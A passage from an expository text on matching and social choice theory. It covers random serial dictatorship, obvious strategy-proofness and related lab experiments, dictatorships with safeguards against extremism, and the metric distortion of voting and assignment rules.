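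Pycia and Troyan assume equal numbers of people and objects, strict rankings, and exactly one object for each person. They prove that any obviously strategy-proof procedure that is also efficient and symmetric gives every assignment the same probability as random serial dictatorship does. Symmetric means that exchanging two people's roles changes nothing.

The procedure can look different from serial dictatorship. In one example, the first person may take x or y at once, or pass. If she passes, she gets either z or, if someone else takes z, a free choice between x and y. Passing therefore can't hurt her if she likes z best. This procedure is obviously strategy-proof and efficient, and drawing the roles by lot makes it equivalent to random serial dictatorship.

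Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, found another condition that, together with efficiency and equal treatment, only random serial dictatorship satisfies. The condition is a version of monotonicity for lotteries. If rankings change so that nobody moves any object above the one they receive in a particular assignment, that assignment must not become less likely. Basteck allows several identical copies of an object, such as places at a school, and his theorem implies the earlier results about randomly assigned roles.

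A serial dictatorship with a fixed order resists manipulation by groups, but drawing the order by lot loses this property. According to *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems* (2016), no random rule can resist group manipulation, always produce efficient assignments, and treat equals equally all at once.

An example from Chen and de Raaij shows how a group can gain by misreporting together. Ann and Ben rank four rooms abcd, while Cat and Dora rank them bacd. If they choose in a random order, each gets their favourite with probability 5/12 and their second choice with probability 1/12. If all four falsely move their second choice below c, each gets their favourite with probability 1/2, and their chances of getting c and d stay the same. But anyone who expects the others to keep to this agreement does better by ranking the rooms truthfully.

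### Housing queues, room draws and school places

Coreno and Feng give first-come, first-served queues for public housing as an example of choosing in turn. Cho's examples of similar problems include allocating dormitory rooms, offices, parking spaces and organs from deceased donors. Chen and de Raaij mention school systems where some pupils have no place after the main round, and officials then usually consider only the pupils' preferences.

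These settings fit the theory to different degrees. In a room draw, all the rooms are available at the start and each student can see what is left. A housing office, however, may have only a few flats at a time. An applicant at the head of the queue who can refuse a flat and wait has to guess what will become available later, which the standard model excludes.

Friendships can also complicate a room draw. If Ann chooses first and mainly wants to live next to Cat, her best room depends on which one Cat will take. The proof that Ann can safely take her favourite assumes that she cares only about her own room, so it doesn't apply here.

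Choosing in turn also helps people decide what is worth investigating. Suppose room a is worth 4 to Ann, and room b is equally likely to be worth 8 or nothing. If she chooses first, inspecting room b raises her expected value from 4 to 6, because she can take it if it turns out to be worth 8. If she owns room a and can get room b only by trading with Ben, who is 50% likely to want room a, inspecting room b raises her expected value only to 5. An inspection that costs her 1.5 is therefore worthwhile only if she chooses first. *Serial dictatorship* (2015) shows that when people have to learn their own preferences, a serial dictatorship can be better for everyone in expectation than top trading cycles.

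Amsterdam assigns pupils to secondary schools in a random order, using rankings that families submit in advance. Basteck notes that this procedure is still strategy-proof, but not obviously strategy-proof. A family choosing in person sees which schools still have places, while a family submitting a list has to reason about every order the lottery might produce.

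## Whether participants can see that truth is best

Under a strategy-proof rule nobody can gain by lying, but people who don't realise this may lie anyway. An organiser who wants honest reports needs participants to recognise that honesty is best, and a proof of strategy-proofness cannot guarantee that they will.

New doctors in the United States find hospital posts through a national scheme that uses their ranked lists. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), applicants in computer simulations had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying, and the organisers advise applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Yet 17% of applicants in a survey said they had submitted a false list. Such answers are hard to check because only the applicants know what they wanted. Rees-Jones and Skowronek recruited medical students who had recently used the scheme and had them play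 for money under the same algorithm, and 23% submitted false lists.

Some applicants submit lists that are clearly mistaken whatever their tastes. When students can apply for the same degree programme with or without a scholarship, some rank the version without the scholarship higher. This doesn't hurt a student who had no chance of the scholarship, so these lists are better evidence that applicants are confused than that they are harmed.

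Participants may rank their options honestly out of habit, so honest rankings don't prove that they understand strategy-proofness. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), an experiment on a widely used matching procedure, therefore tests understanding separately from truthful reporting.

### Comparing the worst with the best

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed obvious strategy-proofness to explain why people recognise the best plan under some strategy-proof procedures and miss it under others. It requires that, at each decision where the truthful plan first differs from another plan, the worst result of the truthful plan be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. These results range over everything the other participants might do and every way chance might fall. A plan that meets this requirement is obviously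 dominant. Ordinary strategy-proofness requires only that the truthful plan do at least as well in each of these cases taken separately.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat divide three rooms by serial dictatorship. If they choose in person, the procedure is obviously strategy-proof because, as *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* explains, each person moves once and chooses from a set of rooms that is already fixed.

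Now suppose they submit lists before they know the order, and the organiser chooses for them. The table shows what Ann would get from an honest list and from one that swaps her top two rooms.

| Rooms left at Ann's turn | Honest list, abc | False list, bac |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b |
| a, b | a | b |
| a, c | a | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| a | a | a |
| b | b | b |
| c | c | c |

The honest list could leave her with c, and the false one could get her a, so the procedure fails Li's test. The honest list is still her best choice because it does at least as well in every row of the table, but she has to check each row to see this.

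Li models a person who can't reason in this way, who knows which outcomes each plan might produce but can't compare the plans' outcomes case by case. Ann would know that either list might get her any of the three rooms, but that would also be true under some procedure that rewarded the false list. Li proves that the plans such a person can recognise as dominant are exactly the obviously dominant ones.

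Li also proves that a rule can be carried out by an obviously strategy-proof procedure exactly when an organiser can carry it out by making each participant only promises that the participant could catch the organiser breaking. If Ann chooses a room in person, she can check that she receives it, but if she submits a list, she has to trust the organiser to process the other lists correctly.

### Choosing in turn and submitting lists

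Li tested the two forms of serial dictatorship on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Each group played ten games, and in each game the players divided four cash prizes of different values, none above $1.25. Half the groups chose in turn and half submitted lists. Players knew their own priority score but not the others'.

If everyone follows the truthful plan, the player with the highest priority gets the largest prize, the next player gets the second largest, and so on. This happened in 93% of games in which players chose in turn and 64% of games in which they submitted lists. Practice did not remove the difference. Groups submitting lists missed this outcome in 43% of their first five games and 29% of their last five, a fall small enough to be due to chance, while groups choosing in turn missed it in 8% and 7%.

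Participants made errors in 29% of the lists. The most common error was to put the second-largest prize first and the largest second, as in Ann's false list. This would make sense under plurality voting, where a vote for a favourite with no chance of winning is wasted, but under serial dictatorship, a player whose first choice is taken gets the next available prize on their list.

Higher stakes did not help much. In 2017 Li had another 404 students play a single game for prizes twelve times as large. The expected result did not occur in 40% of the games with lists and 8% of those with turns. Players who submitted false lists earned an average of $2.30 less than they would have with honest ones.

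The design rules out some explanations. All players valued the prizes the same way and knew it, so they didn't have to guess one another's tastes. The total value of the prizes was fixed, so nobody could help the group as a whole by lying. But players who chose in turn also had a simpler task, because they picked one prize from those still available instead of ranking four. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this simplicity from that of obvious strategy-proofness.

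### Provisional choices

*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) adds a procedure between the two. In the serial dictatorship version, everyone first picks an object from the full menu. The highest-priority person keeps their pick, and anyone else who picked the same object chooses again from what is left. The process continues down the order. Participants choose from menus, as they do when choosing in turn, but they may lose what they pick, so the procedure is not obviously strategy-proof.

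Bó and Hakimov ran the experiment in Berlin with 296 students in groups of eight. Each student earned €22 for receiving their favourite of eight objects, €19 for their second favourite, and so on down to €1. Bó and Hakimov also tested top trading cycles, in which people exchange objects they control. An obviously strategy-proof version of this rule exists only if priorities are restricted so that at most two people control all the remaining objects at any time. The table shows how often participants followed the truthful plan.

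| Rule | Lists | Provisional picks | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, restricted priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, general priorities | 35% | 55% | None exists |

Under serial dictatorship, replacing lists with menus made no significant difference to honesty, but making each choice final did. Under top trading cycles, menus increased honesty even though participants' picks were provisional. Obvious strategy-proofness therefore can't explain all the differences in honesty.

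Obvious strategy-proofness also covers decisions of very different difficulty. In the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles, participants who already controlled their favourite remaining object only had to claim it, and they followed the truthful plan 93% of the time. Others had to turn down everything they controlled in the hope of a trade, and only 56% of them did everything the truthful plan required. Pycia and Troyan (2023) proposed a stricter standard, strong obvious strategy-proofness, under which an action must be safe even if the participant chooses badly later. Choosing in turn meets this standard because nobody has a later decision to make.

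Some features of the experiment favoured choosing in turn. Bó and Hakimov counted a list as truthful only if all eight objects were in the right order, whereas someone choosing in turn made a single pick. When Bó and Hakimov ignored errors below the object a participant received, choosing in turn kept its advantage, but under top trading cycles with restricted priorities, the difference between lists and provisional picks was no longer significant. Participants also always played serial dictatorship last. By then, those who chose in turn had played 14 rounds of another obviously strategy-proof procedure and may have benefited from the practice.

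More honesty did not always lead to better results. Under serial dictatorship, participants received on average their 2.49th choice with lists, their 2.35th with provisional picks and their 2.37th when choosing in turn. Someone who makes a mistaken provisional pick often loses it to a person with higher priority and can then choose again, whereas a mistake made when choosing in turn is final.

*Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) compared random serial dictatorship with top trading cycles starting from randomly assigned objects. The two mechanisms are equivalent when everyone is honest, but random serial dictatorship performed better in the laboratory.

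### An easier way to find the truth

Zhang argued in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (October 2026) that people can find the best plan by comparing plans that are nearly the same, without comparing worst cases with best cases. Ann's lists abc and bac differ only in the order of a and b, and the table of rooms shows that they give different results only if both rooms are left. In that case, she only has to ask herself which of the two rooms she prefers.

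Zhang calls two lists neighbours if swapping two adjacent entries turns one into the other. If Ann starts with the list cba, she can improve it to bca, then to bac and finally to abc, comparing only two rooms at each step. Zhang proves that such improvements always lead to the true ranking under serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance, the standard matching procedure, provided that every adjacent swap could make a difference in some case.

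Participants who choose in turn face this comparison directly, since someone who sees a and b has to decide between them. Li's experiment therefore made the procedure obviously strategy-proof and, at the same time, made the useful comparison easier to notice.

An experiment on auctions comes closer to separating them. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but not an obviously dominant one. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and staying in until the price reaches one's value is obviously dominant. Li found that prices were 31 percentage points more likely to end within $2 of the truthful-bidding price in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction.

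Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) had some participants submit sealed bids and then watch a rising clock determine the result. The clock did not change the incentives, so the auction was still not obviously strategy-proof. Zhang reports that the clock nevertheless removed about half the difference in untruthful bidding between the sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders saw their rivals drop out. Letting people bid while the clock was running removed a further 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals dropped out removed almost 40%, although this information did not affect their best bid.

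Zhang attributes the effect of watching the clock to the comparison between neighbouring bids, since the clock settles each bid one price at a time. But the participants may have learned from seeing what happened to their bids. The improvement came about one round late, which fits both explanations. Other results fit Zhang's explanation less well. Provisional picks also make the comparison easier to notice, yet they did not significantly increase honesty under serial dictatorship. Zhang also cites a rationing experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez, in which people answered one small question at a time under an obviously strategy-proof procedure. This produced the intended outcome no more often than direct reports did, apparently because mistakes accumulated over the many steps.

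Neither explanation covers every kind of difficulty. Li points out that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, because each question has a correct answer whatever anyone else does, but finding that answer is hard.

### The return towards a dictator

If an organiser insists on obvious strategy-proofness, many of the ways around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer work. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) shows that even majority voting between two options is not obviously strategy-proof. Suppose Ann, the first of three voters, prefers a to b. If she votes for a, the other two might both vote for b, and b would win. If she votes for b, the others might both vote for a, and a would win. Her worst result from voting honestly is therefore worse than her best result from lying, which obvious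 strategy-proofness does not allow.

An obviously strategy-proof procedure can implement a requirement of unanimity. In the example of the two partners who keep a unless both prefer b, the organiser can ask Ann either to impose a or to leave the decision to Ben. If she prefers b, the worst that can happen when she leaves it to Ben is a, which she would also get by imposing it. More generally, Bade and Gonczarowski prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes is obviously strategy-proof only if people choose one at a time, each either imposing one particular outcome or passing, until someone gets a free choice between the two.

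The median rule fails for the same reason as majority voting. In the library example, Ann's ideal is 2 million. If she honestly reports 2, the others might both report 10, and the median would be 10. If she reports 3, they might both report 2, and she would get her ideal. Asking the voters one at a time does not help, because whoever has the first real decision faces the same problem.

Voters may still learn to be honest under a median rule if someone explains it well. Zhang, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas found that describing such a rule through menus increased honest reporting. A similar description made no difference in a sealed-bid auction.

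Bade and Gonczarowski identify every unanimous rule that is obviously strategy-proof when voters have single-peaked preferences and the alternatives are whole numbers. They call these rules dictatorships with safeguards against extremism. The dictator may choose freely from a central set of alternatives, but needs other people's consent to go beyond it. The further the dictator wants to go, the more people have to agree.

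Suppose Dora is the dictator and the council can spend any whole number of millions from 0 to 10. Ben can block amounts below 3 or above 6, and Cat can block amounts below 2 or above 8. The central set is then 3 to 6, where neither can interfere. In general, each person i other than the dictator has a lower limit lᵢ, an upper limit rᵢ and an ideal amount pᵢ. The outcome is the amount closest to Dora's ideal that lies, for every such person, between

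min(lᵢ, pᵢ) and max(rᵢ, pᵢ).

| Dora's ideal | Ben's ideal | Cat's ideal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, Dora gets 4 although the other two want 9, which the median rule would select. In the second, Ben limits her to 6. In the fourth, Ben would accept more than 8, but Cat would not.

The organiser can run this rule by first asking Dora to choose an amount from 3 to 6 or to say "more" or "less". If she says "more", the amount rises from 6 one step at a time until someone stops it, and the amount at that point is the outcome. Dora and Ben may stop it at any point, and Cat may do so once it reaches 8. Suppose Ben's ideal is 7. At 6, he can let the amount rise and stop it at 7, so continuing can't leave him with anything worse than 6. At 7, he gets his ideal by stopping. Dora also takes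 no risk by saying "more" if her ideal is above 6, because her worst possible outcome is then 6, which is the best she could have chosen from 3 to 6.

The name of this family is somewhat misleading, because some of its members have no dictator in the ordinary sense. If the central set contains only 0 and everyone can block any increase, the rule selects the lowest ideal. That rule is anonymous, and the organiser can run it by raising the amount from 0 until someone stops it. The rule that selects the highest ideal works the same way from the other end. Among rules that select the ideal at a fixed position in the order, such as the lowest or second lowest, only these two pass.

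In Bade and Gonczarowski's theorem, the alternatives are whole numbers, so a rule may also let a particular voter send the choice between two neighbouring amounts to a separate procedure for two outcomes. This is no longer possible if the rule has to work for finer and finer divisions of the scale.

Obvious strategy-proofness also limits the ways of allocating objects, as the uniqueness result for random serial dictatorship has already shown. Li proves that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can carry out top trading cycles among three or more owners. Suppose Ann owns a, likes b best and c second, and must commit to a request before the others do. If she honestly asks for b, its owner may trade with Cat instead, and Ann keeps a. If she asks for c, she gets it if Cat wants a.

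### Allowing a little guesswork

In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) relax strategy-proofness. They call a procedure strategically simple if people can work out their best choice from their beliefs about the others' preferences and the certainty that the others won't choose dominated strategies. Nobody needs to consider what the others believe. In the Borda example, by contrast, Alice had to guess how Bob would vote, and his best vote depended on what he expected from her.

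Suppose Dora selects two of three alternatives, and Ann, Ben and Cat then decide between them by majority vote. The three voters have no reason to lie. Dora values a at 1, b at 0.6 and c at 0, and she thinks a would beat b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.8. Her expected value is 0.72 if she selects a and b, and 0.8 if she selects a and c, so she selects a and c. If she thought a had only a 0.7 chance against c, she would select a and b. She therefore has no dominant strategy, but she needs to predict only how the others rank the alternatives. She can still guess wrong and end up with c, her last choice.

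All procedures with dominant strategies, including dictatorships, are strategically simple. Börgers and Li prove that, if the possible preferences and beliefs are varied enough, a procedure is strategically simple only if it is a local dictatorship. Roughly, when each person is limited to certain subsets of their strategies, one person determines the outcome, though who that is may depend on the limits. In Dora's case, it is always the same person. Börgers and Li describe such procedures as delegation, because the designer lets one person choose which strategy-proof procedure the others will use.

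Delegation can also improve trade. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 4 for a painting and a buyer would pay up to 8. If a rule fixes the price at 10, they can't trade. If 10 is only a maximum, the seller can offer the painting for 7, and the buyer will accept. The seller has to estimate what the buyer would pay, but the buyer only has to decide whether the painting is worth the price.

When two voters choose among three alternatives, no procedure with a single delegate can treat them equally. Börgers and Li show that a strategically simple procedure can do so if the local dictator is not always the same person.

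## What dictatorial rules cost in efficiency

A dictatorial rule can elicit honest reports and still produce a bad decision. If the dictator has a unique favourite, the outcome is always Pareto efficient, because any other outcome would be worse for the dictator. But Pareto efficiency does not depend on how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose Dora values a at 10 and b at 9, while each of the 99 other members of her club values a at 0 and b at 10. As dictator she picks a, which is Pareto efficient because b would leave her slightly worse off. The total value to the club is 10, whereas b would have given 999. If the others valued b at 1,000 each, its total would rise to 99,009 and she would still pick a. A dictatorship can therefore fall short of the best attainable total by an arbitrarily large amount.

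Adding up benefits in this way means comparing one person's gain with another's, which cannot be done from rankings alone. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, add that people may know which of two options they prefer without being able to put a number on either. They therefore study how good a total a rule can guarantee if people have underlying numerical values but report only rankings.

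### Distortion

The distortion of a rule f is the worst-case ratio between the total cost of its outcome and the lowest attainable total:

distortion(f) = max [ cost of f's outcome / cost of the best alternative ],

where the maximum covers every profile and all costs consistent with it. If f uses a lottery, the numerator is an expected cost. A rule with a distortion of 3 never costs the group more than three times the minimum.

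If costs can be any numbers, two voters are enough to make every deterministic rule arbitrarily bad. When Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b, the rule must select one of the two alternatives, and the voter who loses may care a million times as much as the other. Researchers therefore often assume that costs are distances. Voters and alternatives are points in a space, each voter prefers nearer alternatives, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Every profile of rankings remains possible. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, argue that the space need not describe real politics. The rule doesn't know the distances, so any guarantee has to hold for every arrangement of points that fits the rankings.

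Suppose the dictator stands midway between a and b, at distance 1 from each, and the other n − 1 voters stand at b.

| Outcome | Cost to the dictator | Cost to the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2(n − 1) | 2n − 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the dictator picks a, the group pays 2n − 1 times the minimum, or 199 times with 100 voters. Moving the dictator a hair's breadth towards a makes this a strict preference and hardly changes the figures. If a lottery chooses the dictator, the voter in the middle decides with probability only 1/n, and the expected ratio is

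(1/n)(2n − 1) + ((n − 1)/n)(1) = 3 − 2/n,

which is 2.98 with 100 voters.

Neither rule can do worse than this. Let x be the best alternative, C its total cost and dᵢ voter i's distance from it. If i is the dictator, i picks an alternative at most dᵢ away, which is therefore at most 2dᵢ from x. This choice costs i no more than x would and each other voter at most 2dᵢ more, so the total cost is at most C + 2(n − 1)dᵢ. Since dᵢ cannot exceed C, a fixed dictator costs the group at most (2n − 1)C. Under an equal lottery, dᵢ is C/n on average, so the expected cost is at most (3 − 2/n)C. Anshelevich and Postl proved this bound, and according to *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), Feldman, Fiat and Golomb independently proved a bound of 3.

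With three or more alternatives, no strategy-proof rule has a lower distortion than random dictatorship with equal chances. If all voters are located at x, their total distance to x is zero, so a rule with finite distortion must select x with certainty whenever everyone ranks it first. Gibbard's work on lotteries shows that a strategy-proof rule with this property is a random dictatorship. Unequal chances raise the distortion, because the voter most likely to be dictator could be the one in the middle. If the rule cannot use chance, it must have a fixed dictator, and its distortion is 2n − 1.

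### What manipulable rules achieve

Even without strategy-proofness, no deterministic rule has a distortion below 3. Suppose a rule selects a when Ann prefers a and Ben prefers b. If Ben stands at b and Ann stands midway between a and b, their total distance to a is three times their total distance to b. If the rule selects b, placing Ann at a and Ben midway gives the same ratio. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, found a rule with a distortion of at most 3 in every election.

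Cai and colleagues describe a simpler rule, Kizilkaya and Kempe's Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite alternative that still has points, and the last alternative to lose all its points wins. In the example with one voter in the middle and at least two at b, the rule selects b.

Lotteries can achieve distortion below 3. The two-voter example shows that their distortion is at least 2, and later work raised this lower bound to 2.11264. For years, no known lottery kept distortion clearly below 3 in elections of every size. Cai and colleagues have now found a lottery with distortion of at most 2.1248.

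One method for reducing distortion starts from a game in which one player draws two candidates from a lottery and an opponent names a third. A random voter then picks a favourite among the three. An equilibrium of this game gives the first player a lottery, and drawing a single winner from that lottery has a distortion of 7/3. Adjusting the game lowers the distortion further. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a rule can achieve a distortion below 3 even if it randomises over only two candidates.

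| Rule, with three or more alternatives and many voters | Strategy-proof? | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictator | Yes | 2n − 1 |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | 3 − 2/n |
| Best deterministic rule | No | 3 |
| Best known lottery | No | 2.1248 |
| Limit for any lottery | – | At least 2.11264 |

By this measure, requiring strategy-proofness reduces efficiency greatly for deterministic rules but only modestly for lotteries. The comparison is biased toward manipulable rules, because their guarantees assume honest ballots while the rules give some voters a reason to vote dishonestly.

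Random dictatorship does worse than the best lotteries partly because it ignores any alternative that nobody ranks first, such as the compromise that Ann and Ben both preferred to a draw. Cai and colleagues report that no rule that always selects some voter's favourite can guarantee less than 3 in elections of every size.

The bound also depends on how clearly voters prefer their favourites. If each voter's favourite is at most α times as far away as the second choice, Anshelevich and Postl's bound falls to 2 + α − 2/n. If a committee elects one of its own members and each member is his or her own favourite, at distance zero, then α is 0 and the bound is 2 − 2/n. Mistakes in the rankings can weaken the guarantee. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024), voters rank the candidates with some randomness, and the upper bound for random dictatorship grows with the number of candidates.

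### Dividing objects

Choosing in turn can be far less efficient than choosing one shared outcome. Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, give an example with people and objects on a line. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dora live along a road at points 1, 2, 4 and 8. There are parking spaces at 2, 4 and 8, and one a few centimetres to the left of 0. They choose in that order, each taking the nearest free space.

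| Person | Home | Space and walk in the best assignment | Space and walk when choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0, walk 1 | 2, walk 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2, walk 0 | 4, walk 2 |
| Cat | 4 | 4, walk 0 | 8, walk 4 |
| Dora | 8 | 8, walk 0 | 0, walk 8 |
| Total | | 1 | 15 |

Ann saves a few centimetres by taking space 2, and her choice pushes each later person to a more distant space. The result is still Pareto efficient, because Ann would lose those centimetres under the best assignment. With n people in the same pattern, the ratio is 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million for 20 people. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for a fixed order.

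Trading may not help. If Ann owns space 2, Ben 4, Cat 8 and Dora 0, top trading cycles leaves everyone where they started, because Ann already has her favourite, and Ben and then Cat each have the best space left for them. Charikar and colleagues prove that every deterministic, strategy-proof and efficient rule has a distortion of at least 2ⁿ − 1.

Drawing the order by lot greatly reduces the expected total walk in this example. Ann always walks 1. Ben loses space 2 only if Ann chooses before him, which adds 2 with probability 1/2. Cat loses space 4 only if Ann, Ben and Cat choose in that order, which adds 4 with probability 1/6. Dora loses space 8 only if all four choose from left to right, which adds 8 with probability 1/24. The expected total walk is 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, and it stays below 3.2 however many people we add to the line.

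Random order does much worse in a more elaborate example by Charikar and colleagues, which replaces the individuals with groups arranged so that displaced people can disturb others along many routes. A long chain of displacements then becomes likely even in a random order. They prove that the distortion of random serial dictatorship can grow almost as fast as n, the number of people. Earlier work had shown that it cannot grow faster than n.

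| Rule | How the distortion grows with n |
|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship in a fixed order | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Random serial dictatorship | Between n/√(log n) and n |
| Best known lottery | At most n^0.79 |
| Limit for any strategy-proof lottery | At least 2^(c√(log n)), for some constant c > 0 |
| Limit for any lottery | At least log n |

The table leaves out constant factors except in the first row. The limit for strategy-proof lotteries grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n, so a strategy-proof lottery much better than random serial dictatorship may still exist.

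The best known lottery stops a random serial dictatorship before the last k people have chosen, because most of the efficiency loss arises near the end, when few objects remain. By then it has also sorted the people and objects into clusters of near neighbours. Each person still without an object takes one from their own cluster. If somebody already has that object, the holder moves to another in their own cluster, and so on until the chain reaches a free object.

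Random serial dictatorship does better if we instead assume that each person's values for all the objects add up to 1, so that nobody has more at stake overall than anyone else. Hastings and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences*, recount that the best attainable total is then at most about √n times what random serial dictatorship achieves, again leaving out a constant factor. No lottery that uses only rankings has a better guarantee.

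They also question whether the total is the right measure. If a school assignment saves a dozen pupils five minutes each and adds an hour to another pupil's journey, the total is unchanged.

### Chances that people would exchange

Random serial dictatorship is also inefficient in a way we can identify without comparing one person's gains with another's. Bogomolnaia and Moulin discovered this in 2001, and Manea (2009) gives a simplified version of their example in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*. It involves the four people who could gain by misreporting together. Ann and Ben rank the rooms abcd, and Cat and Dora rank them bacd.

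Ann gets b, her second choice, only if Ben chooses first and she chooses second, which happens with probability 1/12. Cat likewise gets a with probability 1/12. Ann would trade her chance of b for Cat's chance of a, and Cat would agree. They can't trade after the draw, because whenever Ann has b, Ben has a, and Cat has only c or d to offer. But a different lottery could give them the traded chances from the start.

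| Room | Ann, random order | Ann, better lottery | Cat, random order | Cat, better lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 |
| b | 1/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| d | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Ben has the same chances as Ann, and Dora has the same chances as Cat. All four prefer the better lottery for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery gives everyone at least as good a chance of getting one of their top k objects, for every k, and gives someone a better chance for some k. In a simple test found by Bogomolnaia and Moulin, an arrow runs from one object to another if somebody prefers the first but has some chance of getting the second. The lottery is ordinally efficient exactly when the arrows form no cycle. In the example, Ann's preference produces an arrow from a to b and Cat's produces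 one from b to a, so the lottery is not ordinally efficient.

In *Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms*, Lo and Wilson describe this condition as stronger than requiring an efficient assignment after every draw, which random serial dictatorship achieves, but weaker than requiring that no other lottery be better for everyone given their actual utilities.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proposed probabilistic serial, a rule that is always ordinally efficient. It treats each room as a cake, and everyone eats at the same speed, always from their favourite cake that still has some left. The share of a cake that a person eats becomes their chance of getting that room. Ann and Ben finish a just as Cat and Dora finish b, and all four then share c and d, which gives the better lottery in the table.

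This rule is manipulable. Suppose Ann ranks three rooms a, b, c from best to worst, Ben ranks them b, a, c, and Cat ranks them b, c, a. If Ann is honest, she gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she moves b to first place, she gets a share of b before the others finish it, and her probabilities become 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c. If a is worth 1 to her, b 0.9 and c nothing, lying raises her expected value from 0.75 to 0.8.

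Strategy-proofness may therefore prevent the improvement. Charikar and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers about strategy-proof rules that meet one further condition: if a person reorders the objects they rank below some object, nobody's chance of getting that object changes. No such rule gives everyone a lottery at least as good as the one from random serial dictatorship at every profile and a better one at some profile. A rule could still do better at some profiles if it did worse at others.

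Ordinal efficiency does not keep total costs low either. Charikar and colleagues show that when costs are distances, the distortion of probabilistic serial grows exponentially, roughly as 1.054ⁿ.

Other rules also do well on average if strategy-proofness is not required. Lo and Wilson tested one based on Yankee Swap, a party game in which players may take an unclaimed present or steal one from another player. The players then exchange objects through top trading cycles. Lo and Wilson gave each person n points for a favourite, n − 1 for a second choice and so on. With random preferences and 50 people, the rule achieved over 98% of the best possible total and did better than random serial dictatorship. But Yankee Swap itself is manipulable, and the comparison assumes everyone is honest.

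### Two results about large groups

Manea proved that as the number of people and different objects grows, the share of profiles at which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient falls to zero. In a large group, several people will probably rank any given room r highly but not first, and under some order one of them gets r after losing a room they prefer. This gives an arrow from the preferred room to r. If every room has an arrow pointing to it, we can follow the arrows backwards, and because there are finitely many rooms, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

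Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They fixed the number of kinds of object and added more copies of each, as with a few schools that each have many places. As the copies increase, random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial come to give each person almost the same chance of getting each kind of object, so the inefficiency becomes small.

Manea asks whether any improvement exists, while Che and Kojima ask how large it is. Making 100 copies of each person and each room in the four-person example helps answer both questions. People like Ann now get b only if they choose after a has run out but before b has. In a large random group, a and b run out at nearly the same time, so the chance of this falls from about 8% to about 1%. People like Ann would still want to exchange chances with people like Cat, but they would have much less to exchange. With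 more copies, the improvement shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Even with many copies of each object, exact ordinal efficiency usually requires people to have very similar preferences. Manea considers m kinds of object in equal supply, each s times as popular as the next. With ten kinds and a large group, random serial dictatorship is almost certain to be ordinally inefficient if s is at most 8, and almost certain to be efficient if s is above 9.

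The more relevant limit depends on the setting. Manea's first result applies more naturally to a student residence, where rooms may all differ in floor, light and noise. Che and Kojima's result suits school systems with many more places per school than schools. Manea cites Parag Pathak's comparison of the two mechanisms, which used pupils' rankings from New York City. About 50% of pupils had better chances under probabilistic serial and about 6% under random serial dictatorship. For the rest, rankings alone could not determine which mechanism was better. These percentages do not measure how much pupils would gain.

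### When choosing alone works well

The earlier bound on a dictator's choice is C + 2(n − 1)dᵢ. If the dictator is no further from the best alternative than the average voter, dᵢ is at most C/n, and the total distance is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum. A fixed dictator who meets this condition therefore has the same guarantee as random dictatorship, without a lottery. However, rankings may not show which voters meet it.

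Taking turns can also work well because people have more reason to investigate if they choose first than if they have to trade, as in the earlier case of Ann inspecting a room. *Serial dictatorship* gives an example with two houses, k and g, in which the other person benefits too. Ann owns k and Ben owns g. Each values g at 2 and is equally likely to value k at 8 or 0, independently of the other. Ann must pay 0.8 to learn her value for k, while Ben learns his for free. They trade houses only if both agree, and they must answer at the same time.

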